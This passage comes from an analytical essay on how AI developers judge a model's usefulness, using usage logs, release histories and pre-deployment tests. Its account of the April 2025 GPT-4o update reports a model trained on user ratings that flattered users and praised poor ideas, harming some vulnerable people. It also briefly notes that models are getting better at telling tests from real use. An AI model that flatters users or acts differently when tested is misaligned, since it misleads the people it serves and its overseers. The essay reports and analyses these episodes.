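Code completion multiplied the lines changed by 3.28. In the model, that raises output at the next stage by 54%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 59%. Repeating the calculation through the last of the model's six stages gives a 9% rise in releases. This is close to the measured 10%, partly because Demirer and colleagues chose the model's values to fit the results for code completion. Agents did better than the model predicts at the middle stages, probably because they do some of the later work themselves.

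The extra software also attracted few extra users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, while downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to decline.

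Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people haven't had time to find them. Downloads are also a poor measure of much of the software that engineers write. A repair to a billing system never appears in an app store, and a tool that saves twelve accountants an hour a day may only have twelve users. The study is strong evidence that coding activity overstates finished output, but much weaker evidence that the additional software is useless.

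### Learning by users or better models?

The two studies differ on why AI's effect grew over time. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose as they used AI more. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models. They followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch and found that the effect levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5.

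If the cause is what Rosenberg called learning by using, a short trial will understate what a tool can do, but if the gains come from the models themselves, a trial of the newest one might show most of the benefit straight away.

Logs are poorly suited to showing whether better models or more experienced users raised output, because both arrived in the same months. He and colleagues tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, when no real one took place, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones. A developer could separate the two explanations by giving the same model to experienced and new users in random order over several months. This would require a few hundred participants but no public launch.

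### People missing from the logs

A product's logs stop covering people who quit using it. Suppose 1,000 programmers try an assistant that saves 600 of them an hour a week and costs the other 400 two hours. On average, they lose 12 minutes a week. If the 400 give up after a month, later logs contain only people who save an hour. The developer could correctly say that its current users save an hour a week. But an employer who saw that figure and made all its engineers use the assistant would lose time overall.

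The people who adopt a tool also differ from those who don't. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they started using AI. Comparing people's output before and after they adopt a tool can also overstate its effect, because people often sign up when they are about to do a lot of work. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, made 137% more commits in the first week, but the increase soon disappeared.

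Outside researchers see even less. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that code completion leaves no explicit traces in public projects, while agents often leave configuration files or sign their work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that public records identify only 24.2% of the people using autonomous agents. Researchers differ in what they can see and whom they include in their averages, which may partly explain why Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

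### Records kept for another purpose

Companies usually collect logs to run a service, charge for it and find faults. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against treating such records as if someone had designed them to compare systems. They discuss self-driving cars, but the same mistakes are easy to make with a coding assistant:

| Mistake | Self-driving cars | Coding assistant |
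|---|---|---|
| Counting an event that differs from the quality of interest | Treating how often a human takes over as a measure of safety | Treating acceptances as time saved |
| Ignoring the number of opportunities | Comparing crashes without miles driven | Comparing complaints without tasks attempted |
| Ignoring the conditions | Comparing cars on different kinds of road | Comparing new projects with fifteen-year-old ones |
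| Ignoring how the record came about | Comparing firms with different access to crash information | Comparing a tool that notices later deletions with one that doesn't |

In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by about 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. If customers with new projects adopt an assistant first, the developer will learn little from its logs about how it performs on old code, where METR's first trial found a slowdown.

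More data corrects these mistakes only if it supplies the missing information. Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because it knew its cars had travelled 7.14 million miles. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often has both the most complete records and an interest in the result. Cursor is in a similar position. It could randomly delay access for some new customers who agreed to wait, then compare how much work customers finished with and without access. But the results it has published for Tab and Composer only compare versions of its own models.

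## Case histories of early release and of models held back

What the people involved have said is the main evidence for why a company released the first version of a product when it did, and what it would have missed by waiting. Experiments and usage logs can compare two versions of a product, but they don't cover those questions. Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code before customers could use it. In 2022, OpenAI released a chatbot that some of its own staff doubted, while Anthropic held back its own. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had liked in testing, then withdrew it within days.

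### Claude Code inside Anthropic

Boris Cherny built Claude Code as a side project while working in an experimental division of Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that engineers across the company flocked to it for months while it was still an internal tool. Amodei was so surprised that he asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

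Amodei's own account, in his conversation with Patel, starts around the beginning of 2025, when he decided that models had become good enough to speed up Anthropic's research noticeably. He encouraged staff to experiment with them but made no tool compulsory. When he saw how quickly Claude Code was spreading, he concluded that it already had a market and decided to launch it, which Anthropic did in February 2025. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) describes the launch as "just a bullet point" in the announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

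Anthropic had therefore learned, without any outside users, that engineers who were free to ignore the tool chose to use it, which no benchmark could have shown. But their enthusiasm didn't show that the tool saved them time. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

On the podcast Cheeky Pint in mid-2025, Amodei also explained why Anthropic wanted its own coding product when other companies were already building such products on its models. He said that a company without direct contact with users may find it hard to know "where the model really needs to go", and that many models seem good at coding but not in the way that matters to people doing the work. An AI developer can get some of that contact from its own staff and from selected customers.

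### What customers added

Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, told Willison in July 2026 how the team now decides what to ship. A new feature goes first to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers, who the team hopes will be brutal about it. The team releases the feature to the public only after it reaches a set number of active users inside the company and enough of them keep using it.

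Their conversation and an interview with Cherny in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, describe several changes in enough detail to see who prompted them:

| Change | Who or what prompted it | How Anthropic did or could learn it without a general release |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one | Staff, who had it from January 2026; the public got it on 24 March | It did, through staff use and outside testers hired to attack it |
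| Keeping a separate tool for editing files, which shows users each change for approval | New users, who like it | Watch newcomers in a small trial |
| Tests for annoying habits, such as telling users to go to sleep | User complaints | Ask staff and selected customers to report annoyances |
| An 80% cut in the standing instructions for the newest models | The team's own tests | It did |
| Protection against deleting files | A user who removed files by accident | Give testers disposable files and careless requests |
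| Cowork, a version for people who don't program | Customers who used Claude Code for other things | Try the tool with non-programmers, if anyone had thought of it |

The file-editing tool shows how a developer can misjudge a feature by relying on its own staff's usage. Wu thinks the team could probably remove the tool without harming people like her colleagues, almost all of whom use auto mode and so don't approve changes one at a time. But newcomers like to see what the program is about to do. If Anthropic judged the tool only by how many employees kept using it, it might remove the tool, and customers would lose something they value. Releasing early to customers reduces this risk if they include beginners.

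Wu also misjudged a feature called remote control, which lets people direct a session on their own computer from a phone. She always started her tasks in the cloud and thought others should do the same. Then many people told her that every night they plugged in their laptops, locked the screens and carried on working from the couch. Her own habits were a poor guide to theirs, though she might have learned this from colleagues, since much of her team loved the feature too.

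The tests for annoying habits show how a lesson from use can become part of research. Users complained that Claude Code would finish two parts of a five-part job and then ask whether to continue. The team ranks such complaints and writes a test for each one in order, so the team can check a new model for the same habit before anyone uses it. Someone had to run into the problem first, but an employee with a five-part job could have done so as easily as a customer.

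Some of what a team learns also goes out of date, as Amodei said products do. Earlier models needed many examples in their standing instructions, but the newest ones did better without them because the examples made them less inventive. Other instructions were right perhaps nine times in ten. Telling the model always to check changes to a web page makes sense for a new layout but wastes time when the user only wants one word replaced. Anthropic now keeps the full instructions for older models and a much shorter set for the newest. Shihipar said this took a good deal of testing, so a team with years of user feedback still needed tests to find out which instructions to drop.

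Cowork is better evidence for general release. Anthropic had built Claude Code for programmers, but people who had never written code used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Users pointed out that the company had made a general-purpose assistant. Cherny's team built Cowork in about a week and a half and launched it in January 2026.

Anthropic might have found this out with a smaller group, since it employs people who don't program. Shihipar described its marketing staff asking a related tool, Claude Tag, to explain product features to them. Somebody would still have had to think of giving an accountant a tool designed for programmers, whereas after the public release accountants could try it themselves. However, Cowork came 11 months after Claude Code, and a trial with a few hundred people in different jobs might have led to it just as soon, especially if early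 models were not yet good enough for such work.

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview and wanted the public's help in finding flaws. Heaven (2023) interviewed the people who built it for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Programmers could already use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's API, along with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. The team's biggest concern was that ChatGPT made things up, but limited tests suggested that it was somewhat more factual and safer than the models already in use. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said the company couldn't wait until a system was perfect to release it.

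Some of OpenAI's staff thought ChatGPT wasn't good enough to launch. In a July 2025 podcast (OpenAI, 2025), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recalled that Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions the night before launch and found only about five of the answers acceptable. Ten questions are too few to settle much. Even if they had been a random sample of what people would ask, five acceptable answers would be consistent with a true rate of acceptable answers anywhere from 19% to 81%. Sutskever also chose hard questions, and someone who wants help with a difficult email may need much less from a chatbot than he did.

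Chen's explanation is that people who build models get used to them so quickly that they can no longer see them as a newcomer would. If so, an engineer at Anthropic who uses a model internally may be a poor judge of what will impress or confuse customers, even those who are also engineers. A developer could address this by showing the model to people who have never seen it.

### What surprised OpenAI

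MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that, by some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told OpenAI's podcast that he wondered on the first day whether the dashboard was broken, and on the third day he expected interest to fade. Altman was still predicting that interest would fade at the Christmas party several weeks later.

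The same model had attracted far less attention through the API. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was not substantially better than earlier models in raw ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, but that it was easier to use. It was better at working out what people meant, and they could correct it by replying. This case comes close to separating usefulness from capability, because the basic model stayed much the same while its form changed.

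The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was also free and open to anyone, and OpenAI had trained it on additional conversations. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models do what users want, said the team didn't know why ChatGPT had spread so fast. OpenAI had learned that people wanted the product, but not which of these differences mattered most.

OpenAI had learned some of this before the release. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said a private test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the chatbot. Schulman said people had been testing earlier versions for a few months and had liked them. During training, OpenAI had also used paid raters' comparisons of ChatGPT's replies to teach it to ask about unclear requests. A few hundred testers could therefore show that the chatbot was pleasant and easy to use, but not that it would spread to 100 million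 people, because that depended on users telling one another about it.

Many of the faults that followed were also familiar. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the company already knew people could trick the model into breaking its rules. The problem became more urgent because so many people were now doing it. However, Schulman said he had underestimated how much users would probe the model's politics, and that OpenAI could have chosen better training data if it had known. OpenAI did learn this from wide use, though a test group with varied political opinions would probably have revealed it too.

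OpenAI wasn't well prepared to learn from its sudden audience. On OpenAI's podcast, Turley recalled that the company ran out of chips and database connections, and that it had set nothing up to run a product. The team had left out conversation history to keep the launch simple, although it thought people would want it, and that was the first feature users requested. Turley was glad the team hadn't spent two more weeks improving the model, because the feedback was more valuable. TikTok comments became one of the main sources of user research in the early days, according to the topic list for his later interview with the newsletter writer Lenny Rachitsky. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI didn't hire a firm to measure how often people used ChatGPT until early 2023, and that some colleagues asked why that would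 matter.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. In the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 people, its staff were in awe of the model they had just trained, according to Perrigo's *TIME* profile, *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training to spring 2022. The company decided to use Claude for safety research before offering it to the public, and began deploying it only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. It released Claude to the public in March 2023.

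Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed releasing a model by roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe it was, and that the company wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to start a race. According to the Singju Post's transcript, he added that the choice had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture.

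Amodei was more definite in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. NDTV quotes him on the early version of Claude and his fear of setting off an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* adds his estimate of the benefit: "probably the world gained a few months". He also said Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by holding Claude back.

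The dates give a rough check on those few months. If Anthropic could have launched Claude in June 2022, ChatGPT came out about five months later. Amodei's own figure implies a launch six months before Claude's actual release, in September, which was less than three months before ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back could do little to delay the race ChatGPT had started.

Even the shorter gain assumes that Claude would have had the effect ChatGPT had. OpenAI's staff couldn't explain why ChatGPT became popular when their earlier releases had not, so nobody can be confident that a little-known company with 50 employees would have had the same success. Claude might have become famous in September, or it might have attracted a few thousand programmers and had no wider effect.

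The commercial cost is hard to estimate for the same reason. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. An earlier launch might have brought in more, particularly from consumers. Despite the delay, Anthropic later learned how to make a product that programmers wanted, and it learned much of this from its own staff.

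OpenAI and Anthropic also considered different risks. In interviews with Heaven, OpenAI's staff compared ChatGPT with models the company had already released and judged that it added little risk. Amodei was thinking about how other companies would respond. Both judgements could have been right, because a model can be no more dangerous to its users than the last one and still bring many more competitors into the market.

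### The flattering update

By 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and OpenAI had much better ways of observing them. It tested new versions on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff try them, and then ran an online experiment with a small share of users. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, still went wrong after going through all these checks.

Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one that did best in the experiment was called HH internally. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI chose to go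 with the favourable results over the testers' impressions.

The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Users complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses and praised poor ideas. One asked, as a joke, whether to open a café serving soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

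### How user ratings helped to cause it

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy and safety. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total rewards are

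honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w

The flattering reply gets a higher reward than the honest one once w, the weight on pleasing users, passes 40%. If three separate changes to the training each raise w by 15 percentage points, any one of them alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but all three together bring w to 45%, and training then favours flattery.

OpenAI has not disclosed the actual weights, but this would fit its early assessment that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, gave the simpler account that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

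Training had pushed the model towards replies that people approve of immediately. The online experiment then measured whether people approved and came back, so it couldn't detect the error because it relied on the same reaction that had caused it.

### What the release revealed

Defenders of early release can point out that OpenAI's fixed tests missed the problem and that its users made it obvious in two days. Chen said on OpenAI's podcast that only a small fraction of the heaviest users reported it and many ordinary users didn't notice. If one user in 100,000 complains in public, 500 million users would produce about 5,000 complaints, while a test group of 50,000 would have a 61% chance of producing none.

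OpenAI also reported learning that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before and had not treated as a priority. This change in behaviour arose from use, like the changes in the factories von Hippel and Tyre studied. It also made flattery more dangerous, because someone deciding whether to leave a job or stop taking medication needs more than agreement.

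But some of OpenAI's testers had noticed the fault before launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI could have asked a few hundred people in the experiment to discuss a bad business plan and had someone read the replies. It could have organised a study of that size, since in autumn 2024 it had worked with MIT on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. That study found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it was a reason to doubt that a product was helping people just because they came back every day.

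Release also did not expose the whole problem quickly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored had come out in late March and was also flattering. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before. OpenAI described the restored model as having more balanced responses. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model can be less flattering than HH and still flatter people too much. Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence but not for signs of distress, so the evidence was in the logs for weeks before anyone looked for it.

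Some people suffered serious harm that spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. These cases can't show how often flattery was the cause, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. But they do mean that users bore part of the burden of what OpenAI was learning.

OpenAI's remedies rely more on research and limited access than on general release. It promised to test for flattery before launch, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when online experiments go well, and in some cases to add an early trial for volunteers. It also said real-world use would keep revealing problems its tests had missed. But users may not want less flattery. When OpenAI introduced the less flattering GPT-5 that August, some said it was cold and felt they had lost a friend.

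Anthropic's rule for new Claude Code features also depends on whether people keep using them. That is probably safer for a coding tool, because an engineer eventually finds out whether her program works, even if the tool praised it. Someone who asks whether his idea is brilliant may never get such a clear answer.

### What the histories leave out

People have written the history of Claude Code because it succeeded. If Anthropic's staff had taken to 20 internal tools and customers had liked only five, journalists would mostly have written about those five, and staff enthusiasm would look like an excellent guide to what customers want. Readers would need to hear about the other 15 to judge how good a guide it is.

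The GPT-4o episode has the opposite problem, which is that it became famous because it failed. OpenAI now says it should have listened to the testers who had doubts. That may be right, but it depends on how often testers doubt updates that turn out well. If they had objected to ten updates and only this one was bad, always heeding them would have blocked nine good ones. The rule would look much better if they had objected to only two. Faults that testers catch early rarely become news, which makes testing seem less useful than it is.

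Most of these accounts also come from the companies, and Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for caution. Memory is also a problem, since Chen was describing Sutskever's ten questions more than two years later, after ChatGPT's success had made the doubts a good story. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some without the company's approval, and their report on the restored version shows how much can be missing from an official account.

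Even a complete and honest account could describe only what happened. Anthropic didn't launch Claude in September 2022, and OpenAI didn't spend another month testing HH, so nobody saw what would have followed. Comparing the two companies doesn't show this either, because they had different models, staff and customers. Developers could make future histories more informative by writing down, before each release, what their tests and testers have found and what they expect to learn from users. Outsiders could then see which lessons were new, including those from releases that went badly or that nobody noticed.

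## What can be learned without a general release

Before releasing a model to everyone, a developer can test it on tasks from people's jobs or study how one workplace would use it. It can simulate users or rerun requests that people made to an earlier model. It can also let its staff, and then selected outsiders, use the new model for their own work. Each of these methods is closer to ordinary use than the one before, and each leaves out different people.

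### Tests built from people's jobs

OpenAI asked professionals to turn work from their own careers into test tasks for a benchmark called GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task asks the model for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a report, and often comes with files. The average task would take a professional about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a person's, without being told which is which.

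The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

The graders' reasons can be more useful to a developer than the score. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general instruction for the model to turn its pages into images and inspect them before finishing. The squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Paid reviewers were enough to find the black squares, though customers would surely have complained about them too.

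Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first and redoing the work if the result wasn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109.

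| Model | Win rate | Speed of the model alone, compared with a person | Speed after reviewing and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models and the only one that would have slowed people down. With these review times, a model has to produce acceptable work about 28% of the time to be worth trying. If GPT-5.2 Pro, which won outright 60% of the time, had GPT-5's working and review times, the formula would give a speedup of about 1.5 times.

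The formula comes much closer to measuring usefulness than a win rate does, but nobody timed professionals doing their jobs this way. It probably understates the benefit in one respect, because a person would often repair a flawed report instead of starting again. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Other experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs to be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. That is roughly one in 55 of all tasks. The model would save about 40 hours over 55 tasks, so a single catastrophic mistake that the reviewer missed would cancel the gain if it lost more time than that.

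GDPval gives the model a complete request and one attempt. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to look in a file, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. The professionals rated 89% of the original requests about as clear as they would expect at work, so the benchmark may differ from real work more in its lack of follow-up conversation than in the clarity of its instructions. It also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. The experts included a nurse, but the benchmark leaves out physical work, so it can't show whether a tool helps at the bedside.

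### Work that somebody paid for

Freelance work has proved a much harder test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of 240 whole projects that freelancers had already done for clients, including animations, floor plans and product designs. The projects took people 29 hours on average. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

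Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the improvement to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%. Either top score means fewer than 40 accepted projects, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are only about five projects apart.

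Some of the rise probably came from better test conditions. The first models had an hour and $30 for each project. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a second agent to criticise their work, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. These conditions measure capability more fairly, but a customer would have to pay for them. If every attempt used its full budget, Fable 5 would cost about $950 for each project that a client would accept, while the average project was worth $633. The real cost of running it is likely to be lower, because the testers set the budget high enough that most attempts would not exhaust it. However, the $950 estimate leaves out the time someone would need to find the one in six projects that are acceptable.

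In February 2026 the best model scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute the gap to the Remote Labor Index's longer projects and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. They also looked at APEX-Agents, which tests banking, consulting and law work and mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. The top score there was 30%. A developer relying on any one of these tests could badly misjudge how much its model would help a given customer. Brand and Burnham expect rising scores to go along with real usefulness, mainly for people who hand over isolated tasks and check the results.

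A newer model can also do worse on this kind of work while improving elsewhere. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its overall index but about 45 points lower on its own adaptation of GDPval. The GDPval adaptation uses the chess rating scale, on which a gap of that size means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with the older model. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could use the test to detect this drop before launch, but would have to ask customers whether they would mind it.

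The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require interacting with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Most of a teacher's job falls into one of these two groups.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict usefulness or risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One cause is that models may have seen the test questions during training. Another is that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Some benchmarks try to narrow the gap by using tasks from paid work. The Remote Labor Index also keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it less likely that models have trained on them.

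### Evaluation designed around a workplace

An organisation can also start from its own concerns and design a test to fit them. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, set out a way of doing this, which they illustrate with an imaginary rail company. The company wants to use AI to rank people who apply to be rail operations controllers. It would proceed in four steps:

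1. Interview staff and managers, and read the company's policies, to find out what they care about.
2. Turn each concern into something with a clear definition. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff?" becomes a question about productivity.
3. Describe how the system could bring about a good or bad result. Recruiters short of time might accept the top-ranked candidates without reading the other applications.
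4. Decide what evidence would settle the matter, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether a computer test could supply it.

The last step helps separate questions that need real use to answer from those that don't. A computer test can show how the system ranks a set of applications, but not whether tired recruiters will stop questioning the rankings. Holmes and colleagues say somebody may have to observe recruiters at work to find that out.

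For the engineer with the billing system, the interviews might reveal which files nobody should touch, and review time would be one of the things measured. But interviews reveal only what people know and think to mention, and interviews with staff would have missed most of the surprises in von Hippel and Tyre's factory study. Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried their method in a real deployment. They also warn that many organisations lack the skills for it, and that company documents are often incomplete or out of date. A small school or clinic would probably struggle to use the method without help.

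The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to give organisations shared evidence so that each doesn't have to build its own tests. Under the plan described in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), thousands of people would work remotely through realistic tasks with a commercial AI system, using it however they liked. They would report when they got confused, worked around an answer or gave up, and software would record how often they overruled the system or went back to their old way of working. Automated scripts would run the same tasks, and the difference between the two sets of results would show how much of the system's apparent ability disappears when ordinary people use it.

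A transport company might use this to decide which parts of planning routes and notifying customers a dispatcher still needs to check. It would also hear from people who gave up, who eventually disappear from a product's usage logs. But the participants would be doing substitute tasks chosen by researchers, without the pressure of a late train or a waiting manager. Schwartz and Waters mention a workplace study in which AI led employees to take on more kinds of work and made their days more intense and fragmented. An exercise for a panel probably wouldn't show this, because participants can't take on more of their colleagues' work. FRAME is still a proposal, and it is unknown whether its results will predict what happens in workplaces.

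### Simulated users

A developer can test a new model without human participants by having a second AI model play the user. The developer gives the second model a goal and a personality, lets it talk to the new model, and grades the outcome. A thousand such conversations can run overnight without anyone outside the company seeing the new model.

Simulated patients were a poor guide to real people in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, and an experiment by the Center for AI Safety suggests that AI substitutes for clients have a similar weakness. It built an automated judge to inspect freelance projects as a client would. The Center adjusted the judge until it accepted about as many projects by four earlier models as human reviewers had. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

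| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude. Discovering this required opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, which is the kind of computer work AI agents still do badly. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to choose between two versions. A developer who used it to decide whether either version was good enough to sell would be much too optimistic.

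The judge matched people's reactions to old models, but this did not ensure that it would match their reactions to new ones. A simulated user may fail in the same way, so a developer would need to check it against real people for each new model. Schwartz and Waters add that scripted users follow fixed patterns and can miss effects that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a tool. They hope records from FRAME will help developers build simulated users that choose tasks and give up as people do.

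Simulated users are also likely to be least accurate when they represent people models have learned least about. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A simulated teacher in Addis Ababa might therefore behave much like an American teacher.

### Replaying past requests

A developer can also reuse real conversations from an existing product, with users' permission and personal details removed. It cuts each conversation off just before one of the old model's replies, has the new model reply instead, and compares the two replies. The users' requests include the spelling mistakes, missing details and odd purposes that professional test-writers tend to leave out.

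Replay is good at finding uncommon faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, 1,000 written tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 replayed conversations should contain about ten examples. Someone still has to look for the fault. OpenAI could have replayed users' requests for personal advice before launching the flattering version of GPT-4o, but only if it had thought to check them.

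The method works less well after the first new reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. If the new model's reply is a question about which of two files to change, the record contains no answer, so the developer has to stop or use a simulated user. Replaying an agent is harder still, because the developer has to recreate the files and programs as they were and make sure the agent doesn't send a customer the same email twice.

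Old requests also reflect what people thought the old model could do. A programmer who has learned that an assistant can handle only small repairs will ask only for those, so replaying her requests won't show whether the new model could rebuild the whole billing system. Old requests also leave out people who gave up on the product or never tried it. GDPval does better here because OpenAI chose its tasks by occupation, including some occupations in which few people yet use AI.

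Replay depends on people having used an earlier product. A company with no customers can replay only requests from its own staff or selected testers, so it has a reason to release something. Once it has a product in use, replay reduces what it would gain by rushing out each new model.

### Use by the developer's own staff

Internal use captures what replay misses, because employees can answer the model's questions, try larger tasks as it improves and keep using its work for months. Claude Code began this way. A developer can also require staff to report what they reject, which paying customers have little reason to do.

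An AI company's staff can be good test users of a coding tool, but they are much less help in testing tools for other professions. If the company employs five lawyers and a problem affects one lawyer in ten, there is only a 41% chance that any of the five will run into it, and they all work in the same office under the same rules. Hiring nurses or teachers wouldn't solve this, because they wouldn't be treating patients or teaching classes at an AI company.

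Restricting a model to internal use doesn't make it safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that works on a task for hours with little supervision, after incidents its earlier tests had not caught. An agent with access to the internet or a company's systems can affect people who never agreed to try it, even if only employees may give it instructions.

A developer can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can access, recording its actions and keeping a way to stop it. Each restriction also makes the trial less like ordinary work. An agent that can't reach the payroll system won't damage it, but the developer won't learn whether it could have been trusted there.

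Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about systems that companies use only internally. Secrecy prevents rivals from copying a good idea, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has been careful. It doesn't necessarily slow a race either, since the assistant may help the developer's engineers build the next model sooner.

### Selected outsiders

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

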